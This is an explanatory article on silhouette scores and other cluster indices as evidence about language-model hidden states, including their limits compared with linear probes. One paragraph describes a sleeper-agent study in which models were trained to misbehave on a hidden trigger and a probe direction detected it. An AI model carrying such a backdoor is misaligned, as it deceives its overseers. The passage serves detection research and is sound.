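# Silhouette scores and other measures of cluster separation as evidence about the hidden states of language models

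## Why do researchers measure whether hidden states form clusters?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a long series of calculations to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, and anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can save them.

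Researchers record hidden states because a model's output can be consistent with several explanations of what happened inside it. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Its internal state may differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests, or the word "bomb" alone may trigger the refusal. One easy way to investigate is to collect prompts of both kinds, record the vectors the model produces for each, and check whether the harmful ones sit in one region and the harmless ones in another. The silhouette score measures this separation on a scale from −1 to 1. It compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and researchers usually average the result over all points. An average near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, while an average near 0 means a typical point is about as far from its own group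 as from the nearest other one.

Researchers use the silhouette score largely because it needs no training, takes little compute once the hidden states are saved, and gives one number per layer. They can plot these numbers as a curve across layers, though it is easy to read too much into them.

### From a prompt to a cloud of labelled points

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer ℓ like this (leaving out a rescaling operation):

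h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum at each position. The value of that sum after each layer is a vector called a hidden state. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,800 hidden states. Each is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the full space.

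To choose among the 1,800 states, many studies take the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models reaches only the current position and earlier ones, so a state can depend on the whole prompt only at the last token. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for recording there. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model has not yet written any of its response, so the response cannot influence the state.

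The last token is also a convenient place to compare hidden states. Chat models wrap every prompt in a fixed template, so the last token is usually the same, and any difference between two states at that position comes from the text before it. That difference can reflect any feature of the text, including its topic, wording and length. Kwon and colleagues wanted to compare system prompts but found that the state also reflects the question that follows, so they averaged their similarity scores over many questions to reduce the effect.

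Once the researcher has chosen a layer and a token position, each prompt gives one point, and the prompts together form a cloud. The researcher colours each point by its prompt's category label. The labels come from outside the model, which never receives them.

### One study, from prompts to score

In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Many problems have several distinct solutions, but language models tend to produce the same one repeatedly. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, wanted a search method that finds more of these solutions. They decided to compare hidden states to tell whether two attempts lead to different solutions, so they had to find the layer whose states best separate different solutions.

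The researchers sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 problems, all of which have at least four solution categories. Two expressions with the same underlying logic, such as 7×5−10−1 and 7×5−(10+1), belong to the same category. This grouping is a choice, and sorting the responses by length or correctness instead could give a different score from the same vectors.

A silhouette score depends on how the states are labelled as well as on the model. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded states for the same queries in several languages and computed the score at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with the states grouped by language and once with each query grouped with its translations. The score by language is high in early and late layers and dips in the middle, while the score by query shows the reverse pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports scores for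 texts grouped by emotion and for the same texts grouped by stimulus set, where one set is full of emotional keywords and the other is clinical in tone. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.040 by emotion and 0.129 by set, and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.091 by emotion and 0.066 by set.

Fang and colleagues could not use the hidden state at the last prompt token, because all 512 responses to a problem share one prompt and therefore one hidden state at that position. They instead averaged the states over the tokens of the final answer. This works, but those tokens spell out the solution, so some separation is to be expected from the text alone.

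A second measurement in the same study supports this. The researchers measured how often a pair of responses from the same category was more similar than a pair from different categories (the AUROC), where guessing gives 0.5. Hidden states from the answer tokens reached 0.92, and vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which received only the written answer, reached 0.95. Fang and colleagues attribute the small difference to the many responses that end in exactly the same expression. Averages over the entire response were near chance with either method, at 0.58 and 0.57.

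To choose a layer, the researchers computed the mean state of each category at every layer, then the average and smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distances between those means. They also computed the silhouette score on the individual states. Layer 32, close to the end of the stack, did well on both distance and silhouette, so they used it from then on. Raw distances are hard to compare across layers because the vectors tend to get longer with depth, as each layer adds to a running sum. The silhouette score helps because it is a ratio, so doubling every coordinate at a layer doubles the distances but doesn't change the score.

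Fang and colleagues give no rule for weighing the three measures against each other. *LASA* chooses the layer where the score for grouping by query exceeds the score for grouping by language by the largest margin. Other studies choose their layer without any clustering measure. Choo and colleagues sorted queries by what a model would need to answer them and, for each property, kept the layer where a classifier did best on a validation set. In a 32-layer Llama model, layer 14 was best for predicting whether a query needs outside information, and layer 7 for whether it needs calculation or other processing. Kwon and colleagues, who studied which prompts bring back a behaviour that training had suppressed, used the layer with the highest correlation between similarity and behaviour. This was layer 16 for harmful advice and layer 27 for writing in capitals, in models of the same size and family.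 The best layer seems to depend on the category and the criterion.

Before computing the score, a researcher may also project the points from the full space to fewer dimensions. Fang and colleagues drew their plots using PCA, a projection that keeps the directions along which the points vary most, but their description of the silhouette score doesn't include a projection. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) computes the score after projecting the points to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together, so the score measures separation in the projection rather than in the full space.

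The choice of distance measure can also affect which layer looks best. The Game of 24 study compared category means by Euclidean distance, but the search method it was meant to support compares states by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length.

### What the score has to support

The conclusion of the layer analysis was a modest one: use layer 32. For this purpose the score only has to rank layers. It does not matter much whether the value at layer 32 is impressive in absolute terms, or whether part of the separation comes from the written answer, as long as such effects are similar from layer to layer. And a bad choice would have shown up later as a bad search. In fact the search worked. With 16 responses per problem, it covered 69.1% of the solution categories, against 61.8% for plain repeated sampling at the same temperature, and accuracy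 fell only from 95.6% to 94.5%. (These figures test the whole method. They do not show that layer 31 would have done worse.)

Claims about what a model knows need much more evidence than cluster separation. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decline questions they cannot answer. They asked each question ten times and labelled it "known" if at least seven answers were right and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong. They excluded questions with four to six right answers, which are the ones most likely to have blurred the boundary. During training, the silhouette score for known against unknown questions rose as the rate of made-up answers fell, and the two were closely correlated (R² = 0.945). The researchers conclude that the method works by "more faithfully encoding and utilizing knowledge boundaries".

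The fall in made-up answers is a real result, but the rise in the silhouette score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model is trained almost directly to raise it. The training targets shift every "known" state by α times the difference between the two group means, and every "unknown" state equally far in the opposite direction. If training hits those targets, distances inside each group stay the same while the gap between the means grows by a factor of 1 + 2α, so it triples when α = 1. A higher score therefore confirms that the training worked as specified, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a boundary between known and unknown when it decides to decline. A correlation between the score and the rate of made-up answers over the course of training doesn't show this either, since both change as training proceeds.

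### Three different claims

It helps to separate three things that a researcher might mean by "the model distinguishes these categories".

The weakest claim is that, under some stated distance, points with different labels are far from each other relative to the spread within each group. A silhouette score measures this separation.

Another claim is that the category is decodable, meaning that someone can predict the label of a new prompt from its hidden state. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. They fit the weights on some labelled states and test them on others.

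The third claim is that the model uses the distinction to produce its output. Testing this requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the hidden states during a run and observing the effect on the output. The CASAL study did this to choose a layer. The researchers added the difference between the group means to the states at each candidate layer in turn, then checked whether the model made up fewer answers to unknown questions while still answering the known ones. They chose the layer for this effect on behaviour, whereas layer 32 in the Game of 24 study was chosen for its geometry.

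None of the three claims implies another. A silhouette score describes only the prompts used to compute it. The groups can be far apart because all the harmful prompts come from one dataset with its own formatting, and a probe fitted to them may fail on harmful prompts from elsewhere. Two groups may also differ along only one direction out of thousands. That difference barely affects average distances, but a probe can put nearly all its weight on that direction and classify the prompts almost perfectly.

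A model also does not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from its hidden states. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Choo and colleagues found a related gap. Their probes got all three properties of a query right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test queries, depending on the model, but the same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same queries in words, with four worked examples in the prompt. Information that a probe can extract therefore does not always appear in the model's own answers. This result does not test whether the model uses the information, because a model could be bad at naming the category and still depend on it when it calls a tool.

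A model might also use a distinction that a linear probe can't decode, because the distinction is encoded in a curved or tangled form that no weighted sum picks up. For this reason, Barez and colleagues list "low probe accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper inferences from probing.

A researcher's purpose determines how much of this they have to establish. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's group took the difference between the average hidden states for a few pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the model is doing something dangerous. Projecting hidden states onto that one direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with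 an AUROC above 0.99. The group attributed this to the two sets of states already differing so strongly that many directions would separate them. This result is enough for an alarm, which has to go off on new triggered prompts, so decodability is the relevant claim. The alarm can work even if the direction it monitors has no part in causing the bad behaviour.

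## What does the silhouette score compute, and what does it assume?

The silhouette score comes from cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that sorts objects into groups by similarity. A clustering algorithm such as k-means divides a set of points into k groups, where the user chooses k, even if the points form a single cloud. Rousseeuw (1987) proposed the score and a way to plot it in *Silhouettes*, to help people judge whether such groups reflect structure in the data and which objects fit their group badly.

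### The formula, worked by hand

The score needs only the distances between points and a list of which point belongs to which group. Write a for a point's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b for its average distance to the nearest other group, meaning the group for which this average is smallest. The point's score is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Dividing by the larger of the two averages keeps the score between −1 and 1. When a is smaller than b, the formula reduces to 1 − a/b, so a score of 0.5 means the point is on average half as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. A negative score means the point is on average closer to another group than to its own. For a point alone in its group, a is undefined, and Rousseeuw assigns a score of 0, a choice he calls arbitrary.

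Take four points on a line, with 0 and 2 in one group and 6 and 8 in the other.

| Point | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (6 + 8)/2 = 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | (4 + 6)/2 = 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | (6 + 4)/2 = 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 8 | 2 | (8 + 6)/2 = 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The mean is 0.66, even though the gap between the two groups is twice as wide as either group. The score rises slowly as the groups move apart, and the second group would have to move to 20 and 22 for the mean to reach 0.90.

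Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If every distance in the example grows by 10, the point at 0 has a = 12 and b = 17, so its score drops from 0.71 to 5/17 = 0.29, and the mean over all four points drops from 0.66 to 0.25. The difference between b and a is still 5, but it is now divided by 17 instead of 7. Rousseeuw therefore requires distances on a ratio scale, where a distance of 6 is twice a distance of 3. Euclidean distances meet this condition. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, variation unrelated to the groups can lengthen all the distances, which has much the same effect as adding a constant.

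The score also depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a point with a = 1 and b = 2 gets the same score, 0.5, as a point with a = 50 and b = 100. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman (1989), in *Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation*, therefore suggested plotting tightness and separation on two axes, with one dot per object. The same plot would help interpret scores across a model's layers, since a rise from one layer to the next can mean that the groups moved apart, that each group became tighter, or both.

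### What Rousseeuw used it for

In Rousseeuw's main example, political science students in Belgium rated the dissimilarity of each pair of twelve countries on a scale from 1 to 9. A clustering algorithm split the countries into two groups, with an average silhouette score of 0.28, and then into three, with an average of 0.33. The three groups were four Western countries plus Egypt; Brazil, India and Zaire; and China, Cuba, the USSR and Yugoslavia. No other number of groups gave a higher average, so Rousseeuw chose three.

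Rousseeuw also looked at each country's score. In the two-group version, the algorithm had put India with the Communist countries, where it scored −0.04. With only two groups, moving a point to the other group swaps a and b and flips the sign of its score, so India would have scored +0.04 there. It did not clearly belong to either group. Rousseeuw's plot shows each object's score as a bar, which makes cases like this easy to spot. An average of 0.3 could come from a hundred points that all score 0.3, or from a majority with high scores and a minority with strongly negative ones, and only the individual scores distinguish these situations.

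Rousseeuw gives two extreme cases to help interpret the average. In the first, all distances between points are equal, so every a equals every b and the score is 0 for any grouping. In the second, seven of eight objects are identical and the eighth is far away. An algorithm asked for two groups will put the outlier in a group of its own. The seven identical objects each score 1, the outlier scores 0 by convention, and the average is 7/8, or about 0.88. His advice is to "never merely accept a high overall average silhouette width at its face value", though most people would take such a number as proof of two well-formed clusters.

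When a researcher assigns the labels, an outlier usually lowers the score instead, because it stays in its group and increases the distances within it. Suppose the group {0, 2} has a third member at 100. The points at 0 and 2 are now farther on average from their own group than from the other group, {6, 8}, so they score −0.86 and −0.90. The points at 6 and 8 score higher than before, at 0.94, because the outlier raises their average distance to the neighbouring group. The mean score falls from 0.66 to 0.01. One unusual prompt in a small dataset could have a similar effect.

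### Groups in several pieces

Rousseeuw says that the score suits "compact and clearly separated clusters", and that averages of this kind work best when the groups are roughly spherical. A category of prompts may not have that shape. For example, harmful requests may include requests about weapons and fraud, and these two groups could lie far apart with harmless requests in between.

The same thing can happen on a line, with an outer group {−10, −9, 9, 10} and an inner group {−0.5, 0.5}. The groups are at least 8.5 apart, and the rule "is the point within 5 of zero?" sorts every point correctly. But the point at −10 has one groupmate nearby and two on the far side, so its mean distance to its own group is a = (1 + 19 + 20)/3 = 13.3, while its mean distance to the inner group is only b = (9.5 + 10.5)/2 = 10. It scores −0.25. The point at −9 scores −0.29, and by symmetry the outer group averages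 −0.27. Under the usual interpretation, these scores would mean that the researcher had put all four points in the wrong group.

The inner points score 0.89 each, and the mean over all six points is 0.12. If the researcher labels the two halves of the outer group as separate categories, the mean rises to 0.89. The first labelling scored low only because it put two compact groups in one category.

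*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in curved groups. In nested rings, points on opposite sides of a ring belong together but lie far apart, while a point on the neighbouring ring may be close. In two interlocking half-moons, cutting each moon into shorter arcs raises the score, even though each moon is a single group. It isn't clear how often hidden states form such shapes. A category assembled from several topics or datasets seems a much more common problem, and a researcher can check for it by computing the score for each subcategory separately.

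### Groups of unequal size

The mean of 0.12 in the example above counts every point equally, so the outer group, with four points, has twice the weight of the inner group, with two. Averaging within each group first and then across the groups gives (−0.27 + 0.89)/2 = 0.31.

Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, compared averaging the silhouette score over points with averaging it over clusters on simulated data. They generated four clusters of 100 points, two of them overlapping, and both averages came to 0.623. Then they added 5,000 points to a cluster far from the rest. The average over points rose by 41%, although the overlap between the two clusters was unchanged. The average over clusters hardly changed. When they instead enlarged a cluster close to its neighbours, the average over points fell.

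Rousseeuw's overall score is the average over points, the only version available in scikit-learn, a Python library that many researchers use. Other packages average over groups, so two studies can report different scores for identical data even if neither made a mistake. The score requires the distance between every pair of points, so researchers with large datasets often compute it on a random sample. This can distort the score, because a small group may be nearly or completely absent from the sample. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend drawing the same number of points from each group.

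Unequal cluster sizes also affect the comparison of coarse and fine labels. Teng and colleagues simulated networks with three or eight true communities and chose the number of communities by the highest silhouette score. This method found the right number when the communities were well separated and equal in size. When one community contained most of the nodes (80% in the three-community networks), it often found too few, because merging small communities tended to raise the average score. So a higher score for "harmful against harmless" than for ten finer kinds of harm doesn't by itself mean the coarse division fits the hidden states better.

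Which average is better depends on the study. If harmful prompts make up 2% of a dataset but are the reason for the study, the average over groups is more useful, and reporting each group's score separately is better still.

### Three related measures

Researchers sometimes report other clustering indices beside the silhouette score, and agreement among them can look like independent confirmation. Three are common.

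The Davies–Bouldin index describes each group by its centroid (the mean of its points) and its spread (the average distance from the points to the centroid). For each pair of groups, it adds the two spreads and divides by the distance between the centroids. The index is the average of each group's highest value, and a lower index indicates better separation.

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares scatter between groups with scatter within them. For n points in k groups, it is [B/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)]. B is the sum of squared distances from each group's centroid to the centroid of all the data, weighted by the number of points in the group. W is the sum of squared distances from each point to its own group's centroid. Higher values are better, and there is no upper limit.

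The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between two points in different groups by the largest distance between two points in the same group. Higher is better here too.

Both small examples from above show how the indices compare:

| Measure | {0, 2} against {6, 8} | {−10, −9, 9, 10} against {−0.5, 0.5} |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, mean over points | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.33 | infinite |
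| Calinski–Harabasz | 18 | 0 |
| Dunn | 2 | 0.43 |

In the right-hand column, both groups have their centroid at zero, so Davies–Bouldin divides by zero and Calinski–Harabasz is zero because there is no scatter between the groups. These two indices do even worse than the silhouette score on a category made of two topics, since a centroid midway between the topics describes neither. The Dunn index also drops, because the outer group is 20 units wide. All four measures depend on the chosen distance and give worse scores to wider groups, so a category that scores badly on one because of its shape will probably score badly on the others.

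The Dunn index, however, depends on only two pairs of points, and *A comprehensive validity index for clustering* describes it as sensitive to noise. Calinski–Harabasz depends on the size of the dataset. Replacing each of the four points in the left-hand example with ten copies raises it from 18 to 342. Unlike the silhouette score, it is also closely connected to a particular family of algorithms. *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (2019) explains that, for a fixed number of groups, it is equivalent to the quantity that a partitioning method such as k-means optimises. K-means aims to make W as small as possible, and because the total scatter of a dataset is fixed, this also makes B as large as possible.

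### Where the thresholds come from

Many tutorials include a table for grading silhouette scores. In the version on the programming-course site Hyperskill, a score above 0.7 means "a strong structure", 0.51 to 0.7 a reasonable one, 0.26 to 0.5 one that "might be artificial", and anything lower no structure. The bands come from Kaufman and Rousseeuw's 1990 textbook, *Finding Groups in Data*. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* attributes the lower cut-offs to the two statisticians and calls them a rule of thumb. Rousseeuw's 1987 paper has no such bands. It says only that a very large average score indicates a strong structure, and that if even the best average is rather small, one might do better to look for an alternative to clustering.

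The bands are a rule of thumb, based on the judgement of people who had analysed many datasets. The formula itself has no thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.7. A score of 0.25 means that a point's own group is three quarters as far away as the nearest other group, and calling that "no structure" is a convention. The bands also apply to the highest average score that a clustering algorithm achieves over different values of k. A researcher who uses labels from another source has not searched for the best grouping, so there is little reason to expect comparable scores.

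Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, calculate an upper limit on the score for a given dataset. For each point, they sort all the other points by distance. If the point's group has m members, then a can't be smaller than the average distance to the m − 1 nearest points, and b can't be larger than the average distance to all the rest. This gives a best possible score for each m. The highest of these is the point's ceiling, and no grouping of the data can score higher than the average of all the points' ceilings. For the points 0, 2, 6 and 8, the limit is 0.66, exactly the score of the grouping {0, 2} and {6, 8}. This score falls in the "reasonable" band, but no other grouping of the four points can score higher.

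Sträng and Dinh also ran an algorithm that searches for the grouping with the highest average score on eight real datasets. They compared the result with the known classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for agreement by chance. Three of the datasets make the bands look unreliable:

| Dataset | Silhouette score | Agreement with known classes | Highest possible score* |
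|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical composition of ceramics (88 samples, 2 classes) | 0.358 | 1.000 | 0.403 |
| Wholesale customers (378, 2 classes) | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.574 |
| Handwritten digits (2,296, 10 classes) | 0.180 | 0.803 | 0.463 |

*No grouping can score higher unless it contains a group smaller than the smallest one the algorithm found.

The algorithm separated the two kinds of ceramic without error, though its score fell in the band labelled possibly artificial. The grouping of wholesale customers scored higher but matched the true categories far less well. The score for the digits falls in the "no structure" band, although the groups match the true digits well. The last column warrants some caution because the ceiling can lie well above anything a real grouping could reach. Sträng and Dinh can't say whether the gap between the score and the ceiling for a dataset like the digits means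 that better groupings exist or that the ceiling is too high.

The ceiling applies to any division of the points, including one made by category labels, and takes only slightly longer to compute than the score. Researchers who study hidden states could therefore report it for every layer. A score of 0.15 would mean something quite different under a ceiling of 0.2 than under a ceiling of 0.7.

### From found clusters to assigned labels

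Rousseeuw used silhouettes to compare different groupings that an algorithm had found for the same objects, under the same distances. Research on hidden states usually takes its groups from the researcher's category labels instead, and compares scores across layers or models, each with its own set of distances.

The silhouette score can be computed for clusters found by an algorithm or for groups defined by labels, because the formula doesn't depend on where the groups came from. But the score works well for compact groups, which an algorithm like k-means tends to produce, and labeled groups may not be compact. A low score for found clusters suggests that the data don't divide naturally, while a low score for labels could also mean that the data divide clearly along some other line. Each layer also has its own maximum achievable score, so the same labels can score higher at one layer than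 at another simply because the maximum there is higher.

Biologists have made the same two changes and tested the consequences more thoroughly than anyone has for language models. Single-cell sequencing records the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, so each cell is represented by a long vector, much like a hidden state. Cells from different laboratories or different days differ for technical reasons, and these differences are called batch effects. Integration methods map all the cells into an embedding, a space with fewer dimensions, which should remove batch effects but preserve differences between cell types. To judge an embedding, researchers compute one silhouette score with cell types as labels, which should be high, and another with batches as labels, which should be near 0.

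In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2025, Rautenstrauch and Ohler counted 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that had used silhouette scores to measure the removal of batch effects. They first use simulated cells in two dimensions to show the problem with this practice, because anyone can see the correct answer in a plot.

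One test of the score used three layouts, each with two clearly separate cell types. The layouts differed only in the distance between the types and the shape of each group. Neither has biological meaning, so all three layouts should have scored the same, but they scored 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93. (Biologists add 1 to the score and halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1. On the ordinary scale these are 0.54, 0.72 and 0.86.) In another test, a dataset with cell types that really were similar, one with strong batch effects that distorted the groups, and a deliberately odd edge case all scored 0.65, or 0.30 on the ordinary scale. A reader could not tell from the score alone whether the cell types were alike or the integration had failed.

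### The nearest group decides

The batch scores have a different problem, which is that b uses only the nearest other group. If four batches form two pairs, and the batches in each pair overlap completely but the pairs lie far apart, every cell has another batch right beside it. Every score is then near 0, which is usually read as perfect mixing. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulations of this situation, embeddings with strong, mild and no remaining batch effects all scored between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 for batch removal.

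For hidden states the error would go the other way, since researchers there are looking for separation. Suppose a study labels texts as joyful, cheerful, sad or gloomy. Joyful and cheerful texts overlap, as do sad and gloomy ones, but the two pairs are far apart in the model's hidden states. If each text's average distance is 1 to the others in its group, 1 to the near-synonym group and 10 to each of the other two groups, every text scores 0. The score doesn't reflect the large difference between happy and unhappy texts. This problem can't arise with two categories, because there is only one other group. With more, adding a category can lower the scores of existing points but never raise them, so a score for twenty emotions isn't directly comparable to a score for two.

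Results on real cells were mixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler took several embeddings of the same data, ranging from no integration through crude correction to a full integration method, and checked whether the scores ranked them in that order. A bone marrow dataset came from several sites and had larger technical differences between sites than within them, which is the paired arrangement described above. On this dataset, the batch score ranked the embeddings incorrectly, placing some with stronger batch effects above others with weaker ones. The cell-type score was nearly the same for no integration and crude correction.

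Rautenstrauch and Ohler then tested the scores on two large atlases. On healthy cells from the Human Lung Cell Atlas (584,944 cells from 14 datasets), the batch score ranked the embeddings correctly, but the differences were small, and the cell-type score was about the same for crude and full integration. On the Human Breast Cell Atlas (51,367 cells), the batch score reversed the order, ranking the worst embedding first, while the cell-type score gave the expected order. They note that this atlas has well-separated cell types and limited batch effects, so it is an easy case.

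These rankings assume that the full integration methods produced the better embeddings, which is plausible but less certain than in the simulations. The results show that a silhouette score can rank embeddings correctly on one dataset and in reverse order on another of the same kind, and that you can't tell from the score alone which has happened. They don't show that silhouette scores usually fail.

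Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose several replacements. For batch effects, they recommend CiLISI, which checks for each cell type whether cells from different batches mix in small neighbourhoods. They also propose BRAS, a repaired silhouette score that computes b from all the cells in all other groups instead of only the nearest group, and uses cosine distance by default. In the example with four emotions, b would become (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 and the score would rise from 0 to 0.86. Both measures ranked the real embeddings correctly. BRAS fixes only the nearest-group problem, so a category split into several pieces would still have a large a.

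For cell types, they recommend running a clustering algorithm without the labels and then measuring how well its clusters agree with the labels, using the adjusted Rand index or normalised mutual information, a similar measure based on information theory. Both measures ranked the embeddings as expected. The same approach is easy to apply to hidden states, and it can handle groups of more varied shapes if the algorithm can. But it is a harder test to pass, because the clusters match the labels only if the category is among the main divisions in the data. If prompts cluster mostly by topic, the algorithm will find topics, and its clusters will agree poorly with the labels "harmful" and "harmless" even if every topic divides neatly into the two.

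### High scores from a distorted space

A high score can also be misleading when someone has built the space to produce it. Wang, Leskovec and Regev showed this in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, also published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2025, with a deliberately simple method called Islander. Islander is a small neural network that learns to predict cell types from gene activity, and its last hidden layer serves as the embedding. They tested it on eleven atlases with more than 3.5 million cells in total, and it scored better overall than every established method on a standard set of twelve metrics, including silhouette scores for both cell types and batches.

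On a fetal lung atlas with 144 cell types, Islander's silhouette score for cell types was 0.59 on the ordinary scale, compared with 0.13 for the atlas's original embedding. But Islander distorted the biological structure. Several kinds of fibroblast, a connective tissue cell, form a continuum in the original embedding, and Islander split them into separate clusters. It also obscured the progression from earlier to later weeks of development.

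The positions of the islands were largely arbitrary. Wang and colleagues trained Islander three times, and the silhouette score was 0.59 each time. But across the three runs, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest to one kind of fibroblast. The silhouette score doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on how far each point is from its own group and from the nearest other group, whichever group that is.

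Wang and colleagues designed scGraph to detect such damage. It compares the distances between cell types in an embedding with the distances found by applying PCA to each batch separately, and its scores range from −1 to 1. Islander scored −0.01 on the fetal lung atlas, and the creators' embedding scored 0.50. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the PCA reference may favour embeddings that resemble PCA, so the exact size of the gap should be treated with some caution. The disagreement between the three runs doesn't depend on that reference.

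Islander used the labels in training, much as CASAL, a method for reducing made-up answers, trained a language model to push "known" and "unknown" questions apart. Islander's advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues scored the same embeddings with 14 broad cell types, which it had not trained on, instead of the original 144. Its silhouette score fell to between 0.16 and 0.18, slightly below the 0.19 of plain PCA.

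## Why can the score be near zero when a classifier separates the groups almost perfectly?

The silhouette score depends on average distances between hidden states, which barely change when the groups differ along only one direction out of thousands. A linear probe can separate the groups using that direction alone, so it can be almost perfectly accurate while the score is near zero. A simple model of the data shows how much the two can differ.

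### Two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose two groups of equal size form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with their centres a distance δ apart. In each group, every coordinate independently follows a bell curve around the centre with standard deviation σ.

Take two points from the same group. Both vary, so their difference along each coordinate has variance 2σ². The squared distance is the sum of d squared differences and averages 2dσ², which makes a typical distance a ≈ σ√(2d). For points from different groups, the gap between the centres adds δ² to the squared distance, so b ≈ √(2dσ² + δ²). Since a is smaller than b, the score is 1 − a/b:

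s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + δ²/(2dσ²))

Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have d = 4,096 coordinates. If δ = 10σ, then a is about 90.5σ, b is about 91.1σ, and the score is about 0.006. By the usual rules of thumb, a score this low would indicate no structure.

The best linear classifier for these groups looks only at a point's position along the line through the two centres, and cuts that line halfway. Each group has standard deviation σ along the line, and the cut is 5σ from either centre. A point lands on the wrong side only if it strays more than 5σ towards the other group, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. (Projected onto that line, the same points would score close to 0.9.)

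The centres are 10σ apart in every row of the table, and the only setting that varies is the number of dimensions. The best classifier has the same error rate in every row.

| Dimensions | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5σ | 11.0σ | 0.59 |
| 100 | 14.1σ | 17.3σ | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 44.7σ | 45.8σ | 0.024 |
| 4,096 | 90.5σ | 91.1σ | 0.006 |

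The individual scores are more informative than their average here. If each group has many points, a point scores above zero exactly when it is closer to its own group's centre than to the other group's, which is also when the classifier labels it correctly. So nearly all the points have tiny positive scores, mostly between 0.003 and 0.009.

A researcher has to estimate the true centres, which makes a probe somewhat less accurate. With 100 labelled states per group, a probe that cuts halfway between the two sample means would misclassify roughly 1 new state in 10,000. With ten per group, it would misclassify about 1 in 20. The score would average about 0.006 in both cases.

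Some categories seem to depend mainly on one direction. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied probes that detect made-up answers, using paired examples from three datasets and three models with about 7 billion parameters. Most of the signal was a single shift between the group means, and detection fell to chance when they removed the direction of that shift from the hidden states. To distinguish reasoning tasks from factual recall, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a probe on all 1,024 coordinates with a projection onto one direction. At their best layers, the two had the same accuracy to four decimal places. The comparison used only 400 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, so the full probe may have had too little data to benefit from its extra parameters.

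### What share of the variation belongs to the label?

The silhouette score in this model depends on how much of the total variance the label accounts for. Each group's centre lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups contributes δ²/4 to the variance. Variation within the groups contributes dσ². The label's share is therefore δ²/4 divided by (δ²/4 + dσ²), which is 0.6% in the 4,096-dimensional example, almost the same as the score.

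The calculation also works backwards. A score s corresponds to a share of

(1 − (1 − s)²) / (1 + (1 − s)²)

A score of 0.1 means that the label accounts for about 10% of the variance, a score of 0.2 means about 22%, and a score of 0.35 means about 41%. On Kaufman and Rousseeuw's scale, 0.35 falls in the band for structure that "might be artificial", but 41% is a large share for one distinction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the round-cloud model with d = 4,096, the centres would have to be 106σ apart for a score of 0.35. A score that high from real hidden states is a reason to check what else differs between the two sets of prompts.

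The conversion assumes Euclidean distance and two groups of equal size and equal total variance. It is less reliable with more groups, because b then depends only on the nearest other group.

### Unequal variances

Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the score depends on whether the groups differ along a direction of high or low variance.

If the coordinates have different variances, the only change to the formula is that the sum of those variances replaces dσ² as the total variance within a group. Dividing this sum by the variance along the line between the centres gives an effective dimension. The formula then keeps its original form, with d as the effective dimension and σ as the standard deviation along that line.

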